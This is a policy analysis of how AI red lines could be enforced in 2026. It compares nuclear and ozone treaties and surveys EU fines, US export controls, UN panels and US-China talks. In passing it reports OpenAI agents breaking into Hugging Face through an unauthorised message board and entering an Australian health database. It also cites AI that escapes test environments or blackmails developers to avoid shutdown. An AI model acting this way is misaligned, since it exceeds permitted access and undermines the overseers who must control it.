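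Drafters of AI red lines could use the same combination. For self-replication, the treaty would contain the general ban, and the test would go in an annex that negotiators could revise separately. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which compares nuclear, chemical and biological agreements and export controls, lists how to adapt to fast technical change as one of the main design questions for an AI agreement.

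### The ozone layer: trade, money and regular revision

The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* deals with things governments can measure. It defines a country's consumption of a chemical as production plus imports minus exports. For the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, industrialised countries first had to hold consumption at the 1986 level. They then had to cut it to 25% of that level from 1994 and to zero from 1996, except for uses that members agreed were essential.

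The first version was much weaker, requiring only a 50% cut by 2000, according to IISD's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2025). Members tightened the schedule as the evidence improved, under an unusual voting rule. If they cannot reach consensus, two-thirds of those voting can change the limits on a listed chemical, provided they include majorities of both developing and industrialised countries. The change binds all members, normally six months after the official notice. Adding a new chemical takes longer because each state has to ratify the amendment.

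A vote of this kind could lower a compute threshold for AI, but the process would still be slow. Members must receive a proposal six months before the meeting, so a new limit takes about a year to apply even if nobody objects. The NPT is even slower to amend, because any one of the five nuclear powers can block a change.

The protocol also gave states a reason to join. Under UNEP's *Article 4*, members had to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-members from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. A non-member could avoid these bans by proving that it met the same limits. Developing countries had ten extra years to meet each obligation, and a fund paid to convert their factories. Contributions to the fund had reached nearly $5.1 billion by May 2023, according to UNEP's *Facts and figures on ozone protection*. The protocol has 198 parties, which have phased out 99% of ozone-depleting substances.

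There has been serious cheating. Emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, rose after 2012 although countries reported almost no production. According to UNEP, scientists used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60% of the emissions to eastern China, but there were too few monitoring stations to locate the rest. China cracked down, and *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* concludes that the world probably avoided a substantial delay in the recovery of the ozone layer. Nobody had to impose sanctions on China, but the evidence was public and China had little to lose by stopping a few illegal factories. A government caught training a forbidden AI model would have much more to lose by stopping.

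### What carries over to AI

Nuclear inspection relies on noticing missing material. If someone steals 8 kg of plutonium, the accounts no longer balance. But a thief can copy an AI model's weights and leave the original behind, so an inspector would find nothing missing. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a pocket-sized one-terabyte drive. Since nobody can recall published weights either, enforcement has to work during training, or at the latest before the weights leave the developer.

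Chips are a better match for nuclear material. Building on this, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international agency that would check each country's AI regulation. Countries without approved regulation could not import advanced chips. This restriction resembles the trade rules of the NPT and the Montreal Protocol, and it would give states a practical reason to join.

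Arms control can reach the private companies that lead AI development, even though the nuclear treaty was written for government programmes. Private firms made CFCs, and chemical weapons inspectors made about 240 visits a year to industrial sites before the pandemic. Inspectors still need a legal right to enter. Tech Policy Press' *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* points out that the OPCW studies the misuse of AI but cannot compel a company in San Francisco to hand over its model evaluations.

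AI is also harder than nuclear technology to divide into peaceful and dangerous versions. A power reactor runs on uranium far below weapons grade, so an inspector can tell reactor fuel from weapons material by measuring it. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) describe how researchers used AI drug-discovery software to generate 40,000 potential toxins, including the nerve agent VX. A model that is good at repairing software is usually also good at breaking into it.

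The largest difference between AI and the ozone case is the availability of substitutes. IISD judges that the Montreal Protocol would have failed without alternatives to CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, announced its support for international limits in 1986 and went on to sell replacements. Some AI red lines would also leave companies with a product to sell. A developer barred from offering help with nerve agents can block that function and keep its other customers, and there is little demand for a model that copies itself onto other people's computers. But limits on training compute or self-improvement would restrict the more capable models that companies are competing to build, so the Montreal Protocol is a poor guide to those two limits.

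Some writers think the comparisons do more harm than good. A bad analogy could lock governments into the wrong institution for decades. Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* questions the nuclear analogy in an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei prefers to model regulation on aviation, where an aircraft must pass independent tests before it flies. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is too soon to tell whether AI needs a regime based on non-proliferation, verification or an international monopoly.

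An AI agreement would not have to copy a whole treaty. Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves identify steps that would be useful under all three arrangements. Individual mechanisms, such as a voting rule for thresholds or a ban on trade with non-members, seem able to work for AI even though it is unlike a bomb or a refrigerator gas. This is a weaker reason for optimism about enforcement as a whole, because the most successful of these treaties banned something that the world could replace.

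### What governments can already use

**National penalties.** The EU's AI Act is the clearest example of red lines backed by fines. Since February 2025 it has banned uses of AI including social scoring, harmful manipulation, indiscriminate scraping to build face databases, and emotion recognition at work or school, with some exceptions. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €2.1 billion. Developers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the separate duties that apply to them.

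These fines are large enough to matter, but the Act exempts military and national security systems and most research and testing done before a product reaches the market.

LawAI, a legal research institute, has looked for existing powers that the US government could use against dangerous models. It considers the most promising to be the Defense Production Act, export regulations, emergency economic powers, conditions on federal funding and consumer protection law, none of which Congress wrote for AI red lines.

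**Market access.** A government can also keep a product out of its market, even if the developer is abroad. The European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw it. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, after users had it make sexualised images of real people, including children. Such images of children are illegal almost everywhere, yet a Just Security analysis concludes that the global response failed. Each authority acted under its own law and on its own timetable. Blocking a service gives a country's own users some protection, but it does little against a model that attacks computers across borders.

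The fastest enforcement so far came from the United States, where the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says the administration also asked OpenAI to temporarily hold back GPT-5.6.

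So a government can take a frontier model off the market quickly, without years of litigation. But the US government acted alone, under national security law, not because an outside body had found a breach of an agreed limit. Other countries could not have demanded the order or appealed against it.

Controls on chips work more slowly because they limit what a country can train in future but do not affect the chips it already has. They would be most useful as a penalty in a treaty that states which breach triggers them and how they end. The United States already restricts chip sales to China for its own strategic reasons, which makes it harder to present the same measure as neutral enforcement. China could retaliate by restricting rare earth exports.

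**Outside auditors.** In September 2026 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies are to choose their auditors before they know the standards. Each company also hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid offending it.

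Even so, auditors with access to the companies could later check whether they comply with red lines. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. Enforcement would also require auditors to report breaches to an authority with the power to stop the work, and a voluntary accord does not create one.

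### Who could act against the leading powers

Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, call for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Proposals for an international body differ mainly in how much power they would give it. A proposal on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, builds on a Chinese initiative of July 2025 and calls for a treaty-based organisation that would set safety standards and monitor compliance. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) goes further, proposing audits for developers above a compute threshold and a network of national safety institutes that could order them to pause if the risks were unacceptable. The IAEA had no power to order a pause in North Korea, and this is the power that the United States, which opposes global governance of AI, is least likely to grant.

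If breaches were sent to the Security Council, the United States and China could each veto action against themselves or their companies. A treaty could instead let its own members vote on penalties, as the Montreal Protocol does, but a great power that is outvoted can leave the treaty.

The terms of withdrawal therefore matter. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) includes a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, as the NPT does. The NPT's three months' notice would be too short for AI. A state with 100,000 of the chips in the earlier example could announce its withdrawal, start a forbidden run the same day and finish it two months before its obligations ended. A longer notice period would help, especially if inspectors stayed in the data centres until it expired. If the United States or China withdrew, the main penalty would be that the other resumed training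 too, which deters only a government that believes it could lose the race.

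## How far governments came toward an agreement in 2026

Nobody can enforce a red line before governments have agreed on one. The campaign behind the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* suggested how they might get there during 2026:

- In February, states would endorse the first red lines at the AI summit in India, turning the companies' Seoul pledges into shared risk thresholds.
- The UN's new scientific panel on AI would publish a brief on which red lines are technically clear and verifiable.
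- In July, a UN meeting in Geneva would define a set of red lines with scientists, companies and civil society, and list them in an outcome document.
- By the end of the year, either the UN General Assembly would pass a resolution welcoming the red lines and inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states would open talks on a binding treaty.

The call's signatories want working red lines with enforcement by the end of 2026, but even if every step had succeeded, the last one would have produced only an invitation to negotiate. Governments did make agreements about AI in 2026, mostly on how to talk about the technology and how to warn each other when something goes wrong.

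### India: 87 countries and no prohibitions

The summit in New Delhi on 18 and 19 February ended with a declaration supported by 87 countries, including the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Iran, along with the European Union and a UN agricultural fund (AI Impact Summit, 2026). Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91 countries and organisations.

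The declaration prohibits nothing and requires nothing of the countries that endorse it, which is why both Russia and Ukraine could do so. It deals with access to computing, skills, science, energy use and economic growth. The word "voluntary" appears ten times and the word "risk" does not appear. The passage on security welcomes "industry-led voluntary measures" and a shared collection of tools and benchmarks that countries may choose to use. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) criticises the lack of any accountability mechanism.

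Red lines were discussed at side events, but nothing from those discussions reached the declaration. The campaign held a workshop in Delhi and reports that the same six domains came up again, but it reports no agreed text. On 18 February the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, brought governments and experts together to discuss how states might jointly enforce red lines, according to *Towards a Multilateral Agreement on Enforcing Red Lines* by the Indian non-profit IT for Change. IT for Change held its own roundtable on red lines the same day.

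At a UN session on 20 February, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued for high-level principles that leave out technical details, because "the details are going to change". Digital Watch's *Why science matters in global AI governance* (2026) has the transcript. His advice is good for the main text of a treaty, but someone still has to write down the details elsewhere, because a principle without a test would take governments no further than the Delhi declaration did.

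### What the UN's new bodies can do

General Assembly resolution 79/325 set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members assess the evidence in their personal capacity. The dialogue is a meeting where governments and others discuss cooperation and share good practice. Neither can bind a state, and because both deal only with non-military AI, a red line on nuclear launch or autonomous weapons falls outside their remit.

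The panel's co-chairs, Bengio and Maria Ressa, both signed the call for red lines, and Ressa announced it. As co-chairs, however, they make no policy recommendations. When they presented the panel's first report on 1 July, a reporter asked why it did not propose an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa said the report was usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila because it did not prescribe policy, according to a United Nations transcript.

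This rule would still allow the brief the campaign hoped for. The panel could answer the scientific question of whether two laboratories get the same result from a self-replication test without addressing the political question of whether governments should ban systems that fail the test.

The panel wrote its preliminary report in about six weeks, and Ressa described the findings as the minimum that all 40 members agreed on. The United Nations (2026) summary warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities, and that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. Bengio added that there is still no known technical way to guarantee that an AI system will follow instructions or laws.

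That finding complicates red lines on behaviour. The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 wanted developers to prove that their systems would not cross the lines. If no such guarantee exists, applying that rule strictly would stop frontier development altogether. A treaty would therefore have to set an acceptable failure rate, as in the 300-run test for self-replication.

In September the panel published a brief on AI agents. It describes how OpenAI's agents coordinated the Hugging Face break-in through an unauthorised message board, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The brief gives governments a common account of one serious incident, but it does not provide a list of verifiable red lines.

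The Geneva meeting took place on 6 and 7 July, with co-chairs from El Salvador and Estonia. Participants had sent more than 1,500 written submissions. UN Secretary-General António Guterres named red lines as one of four priorities, alongside safety, capacity and transparency. Civil society groups also pressed for red lines, and Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026), for example, called for clear prohibitions on AI that poses unacceptable risks to human rights. IISD reports that participants stressed science-based collaboration, but its account of the outcome includes no list of red lines. Before the meeting, the United Nations (2026) announced that the next session would be in New York in May 2027. The panel's first full report is also due in 2027, so both will come after the campaign's deadline.

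### September at the United Nations

On 7 September Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, took up the campaign's demand. He told the Human Rights Council that AI that escapes its test environment or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off "is AI that is too powerful" (Türk, 2026, *HRC63*). He called for independent verification and asked countries that host AI or belong to its supply chains to agree on red lines. The supply chain matters because a few countries outside the United States and China make the machines and chips that every frontier developer needs.

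AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's general debate later that month. Four years earlier, only five delegations had mentioned it. On 22 September, Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. President Trump told the same meeting that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

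The next day the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. France, which held the Council's presidency, argued that AI spreads dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise and is therefore a matter of international security. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, replied that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China called for shared global governance, as The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports. China's support is only weak evidence that it would accept inspectors in its data centres, because China risks little by backing an international system the United States has already refused to join.

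The invited speakers were more specific. Bengio asked for the licensing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). He also wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and for fast incident reporting. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow bans that every country could support, such as one on using AI to develop biological weapons, together with systems for evaluation and verification. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises all three speeches.

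Amodei's example, AI that helps people make biological weapons, is probably the easiest red line to agree on, because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids the weapons. A red line that only repeated that ban would change little. It would add something if it required developers to test whether their models give such help and to withhold any that do.

The same day, the Australian prime minister revealed that one of OpenAI's agents had got into a government database of health statistics, as the Center on International Cooperation notes. No international procedure existed for dealing with an American company's system entering a foreign government's computers.

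### The US-China channel

The United States and China made more progress with each other than either did at the UN. At a summit in Beijing in May, they agreed to start new talks on AI safety. China's commerce ministry says the two countries held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026).

On 25 September, after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, with the next meeting due by November. It also announced a channel for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was not clear which incidents would qualify or what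 each side would have to report.

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practice on testing models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, a week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

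Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI safety. It does not specify the guardrails, and Trump said the two leaders had not gone into a definition of superintelligence. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that they will draw up an action plan for relations between the two countries in general. It is unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue was held as a separate meeting. Until one of the governments publishes a text, the guardrails are best treated as a reported intention.

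The rivalry over chips continued throughout. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the disputes the summit left open. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) describes new American curbs on AI chips as a test of the truce. These disputes matter for red lines because most verification proposals depend on counting chips, and a Chinese official has reason to suspect that an American request for a chip inventory is meant to enforce export controls.

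### November: smaller groups and a new deadline

France's Paris Call for AI Safety and Security came closest to the ministerial statement the campaign wanted. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it on 9 November with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the call has no deadlines and no common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The call also does not open treaty talks, as the campaign intended its statement to do.

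Talks on autonomous weapons made more formal progress. In September, Türk told the Human Rights Council of reports that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians, and called for an urgent ban on weapons that kill without human involvement. On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules, and experts now have two years to draw up a text. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that governments left open whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Autonomous weapons are the only subject on the campaign's list for which states have both a mandate to write international rules and a deadline, which is late 2028.

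On 23 November, in Barbados, Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A framework finished a year later would come almost eleven months after the campaign's deadline. A week after Guterres's request, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Human control could become a red line if the compact defines loss of control and specifies what a government must do when it happens.

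As far as is publicly known, no government had tabled a General Assembly resolution on AI red lines by 5 December.

### The routes still open

*AI Red Lines*, a research agenda on the forum LessWrong, includes the question of which kind of agreement would suit a given red line. The options it lists are a resolution of the Security Council or the General Assembly, a deal within the G7, and a bilateral or coalition agreement made at a summit. The table also includes a new treaty and lists the G7 as one possible coalition.

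| Route | Speed | Who takes part | Binding? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New treaty | Usually years | States that ratify it | Yes | Not begun, apart from the weapons talks |
| General Assembly resolution | Weeks or months | All 193 UN members can vote | No | No draft known |
| Security Council resolution | Days or months | Covers every UN member | It can be | One briefing; the US and China each have a veto |
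| Coalition of willing states | Months for a statement, a year or more for a treaty | Members only | Only if they write a treaty | Paris Call, with six countries |
| US-China deal | Weeks, once the leaders agree | Two states | Probably not | Dialogue and incident channel |

A General Assembly resolution needs no American consent, but negotiations can weaken it. The campaign cites the UN's 2005 declaration on human cloning as a success. France and Germany began that process in 2001 to get a binding ban on cloning babies, a goal almost everyone supported. Other states insisted that the ban also cover cloning for medical research, and the Assembly ended up adopting a non-binding declaration by a divided vote. An AI resolution could fail in the same way if its sponsors try to cover both nerve agents and mass manipulation.

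The Security Council can act faster and with more force. In 2004 its resolution 1540 obliged every state to pass laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. A similar resolution could require states to make developers test whether their models help people acquire such weapons. It would fit Amodei's narrow ban well without creating a new international regulator, but the United States would probably veto it, given Kratsios's speech.

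Coalitions have reached agreements quickly before. Canada invited other countries to negotiate a ban on landmines in October 1996, and 122 states signed the treaty 14 months later, without the United States, Russia or China. Many of those states had mines to give up, but an AI coalition without the United States would directly cover at most a quarter of the computing power in the world's largest AI clusters, because the United States has 75% of it, according to Ressa. Members could still set conditions for selling AI in their markets. If the countries that make chips and chipmaking machines joined, they could also set conditions for selling those. These countries would then have to withstand American pressure, and several of them rely on the United States for their defence.

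A US-China deal would cover most of the world's frontier computing power and would need only two governments to agree. Their 2024 statement on nuclear weapons shows that they can agree on a red line. However, a future president could drop an unwritten understanding without notice, and other countries would have no say in what the deal permits.

### Three views of what to do next

The US government's position is narrower than Trump's speech suggests. It accepts dialogue, joint warnings and voluntary declarations, including the one it endorsed in Delhi, but rejects any international authority over AI. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The concern behind this is real, since most inspections would take place in American data centres, and governments with no frontier developer would vote on the rules. If verification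 missed a secret Chinese project, the United States would have slowed down for nothing. This is a strong argument against a treaty that nobody can verify, but a much weaker one against a ban on helping people make biological weapons, since the United States gains no lead from allowing that.

Others recommend starting with a modest exchange between experts. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former US officials argue safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that participants in a discussion at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, also looked for practical steps. Two countries can compare test methods without trusting each other much, and any later threshold would need such methods. But the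 talks could become a substitute for limits, and Chinese officials may be less keen on an exchange that Americans recommend as a source of intelligence.

Supporters of binding rules reply that voluntary arrangements leave each company and government to judge itself. CIVICUS's *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation* argues for a binding treaty of the kind the campaign proposes. Events in 2026 support the supporters' complaint, since neither Delhi nor Paris produced a single limit. But they also count against the supporters' timetable, since the weapons negotiators needed 13 years just to agree to start writing rules.

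The incident channel could produce a small step soonest, because both governments have already accepted it but have not agreed on what would trigger its use. They could agree, for example, to alert each other within 24 hours of learning that an AI agent from their territory has entered computers in the other country without permission. This rule would not require a definition of superintelligence or any inspectors. An intrusion like the one in Australia would require an alert if the database were Chinese. The rule would not forbid anything, and a government could still keep quiet about an intrusion the other had not noticed. But if the other government found the intrusion itself, it would know it had not been warned.
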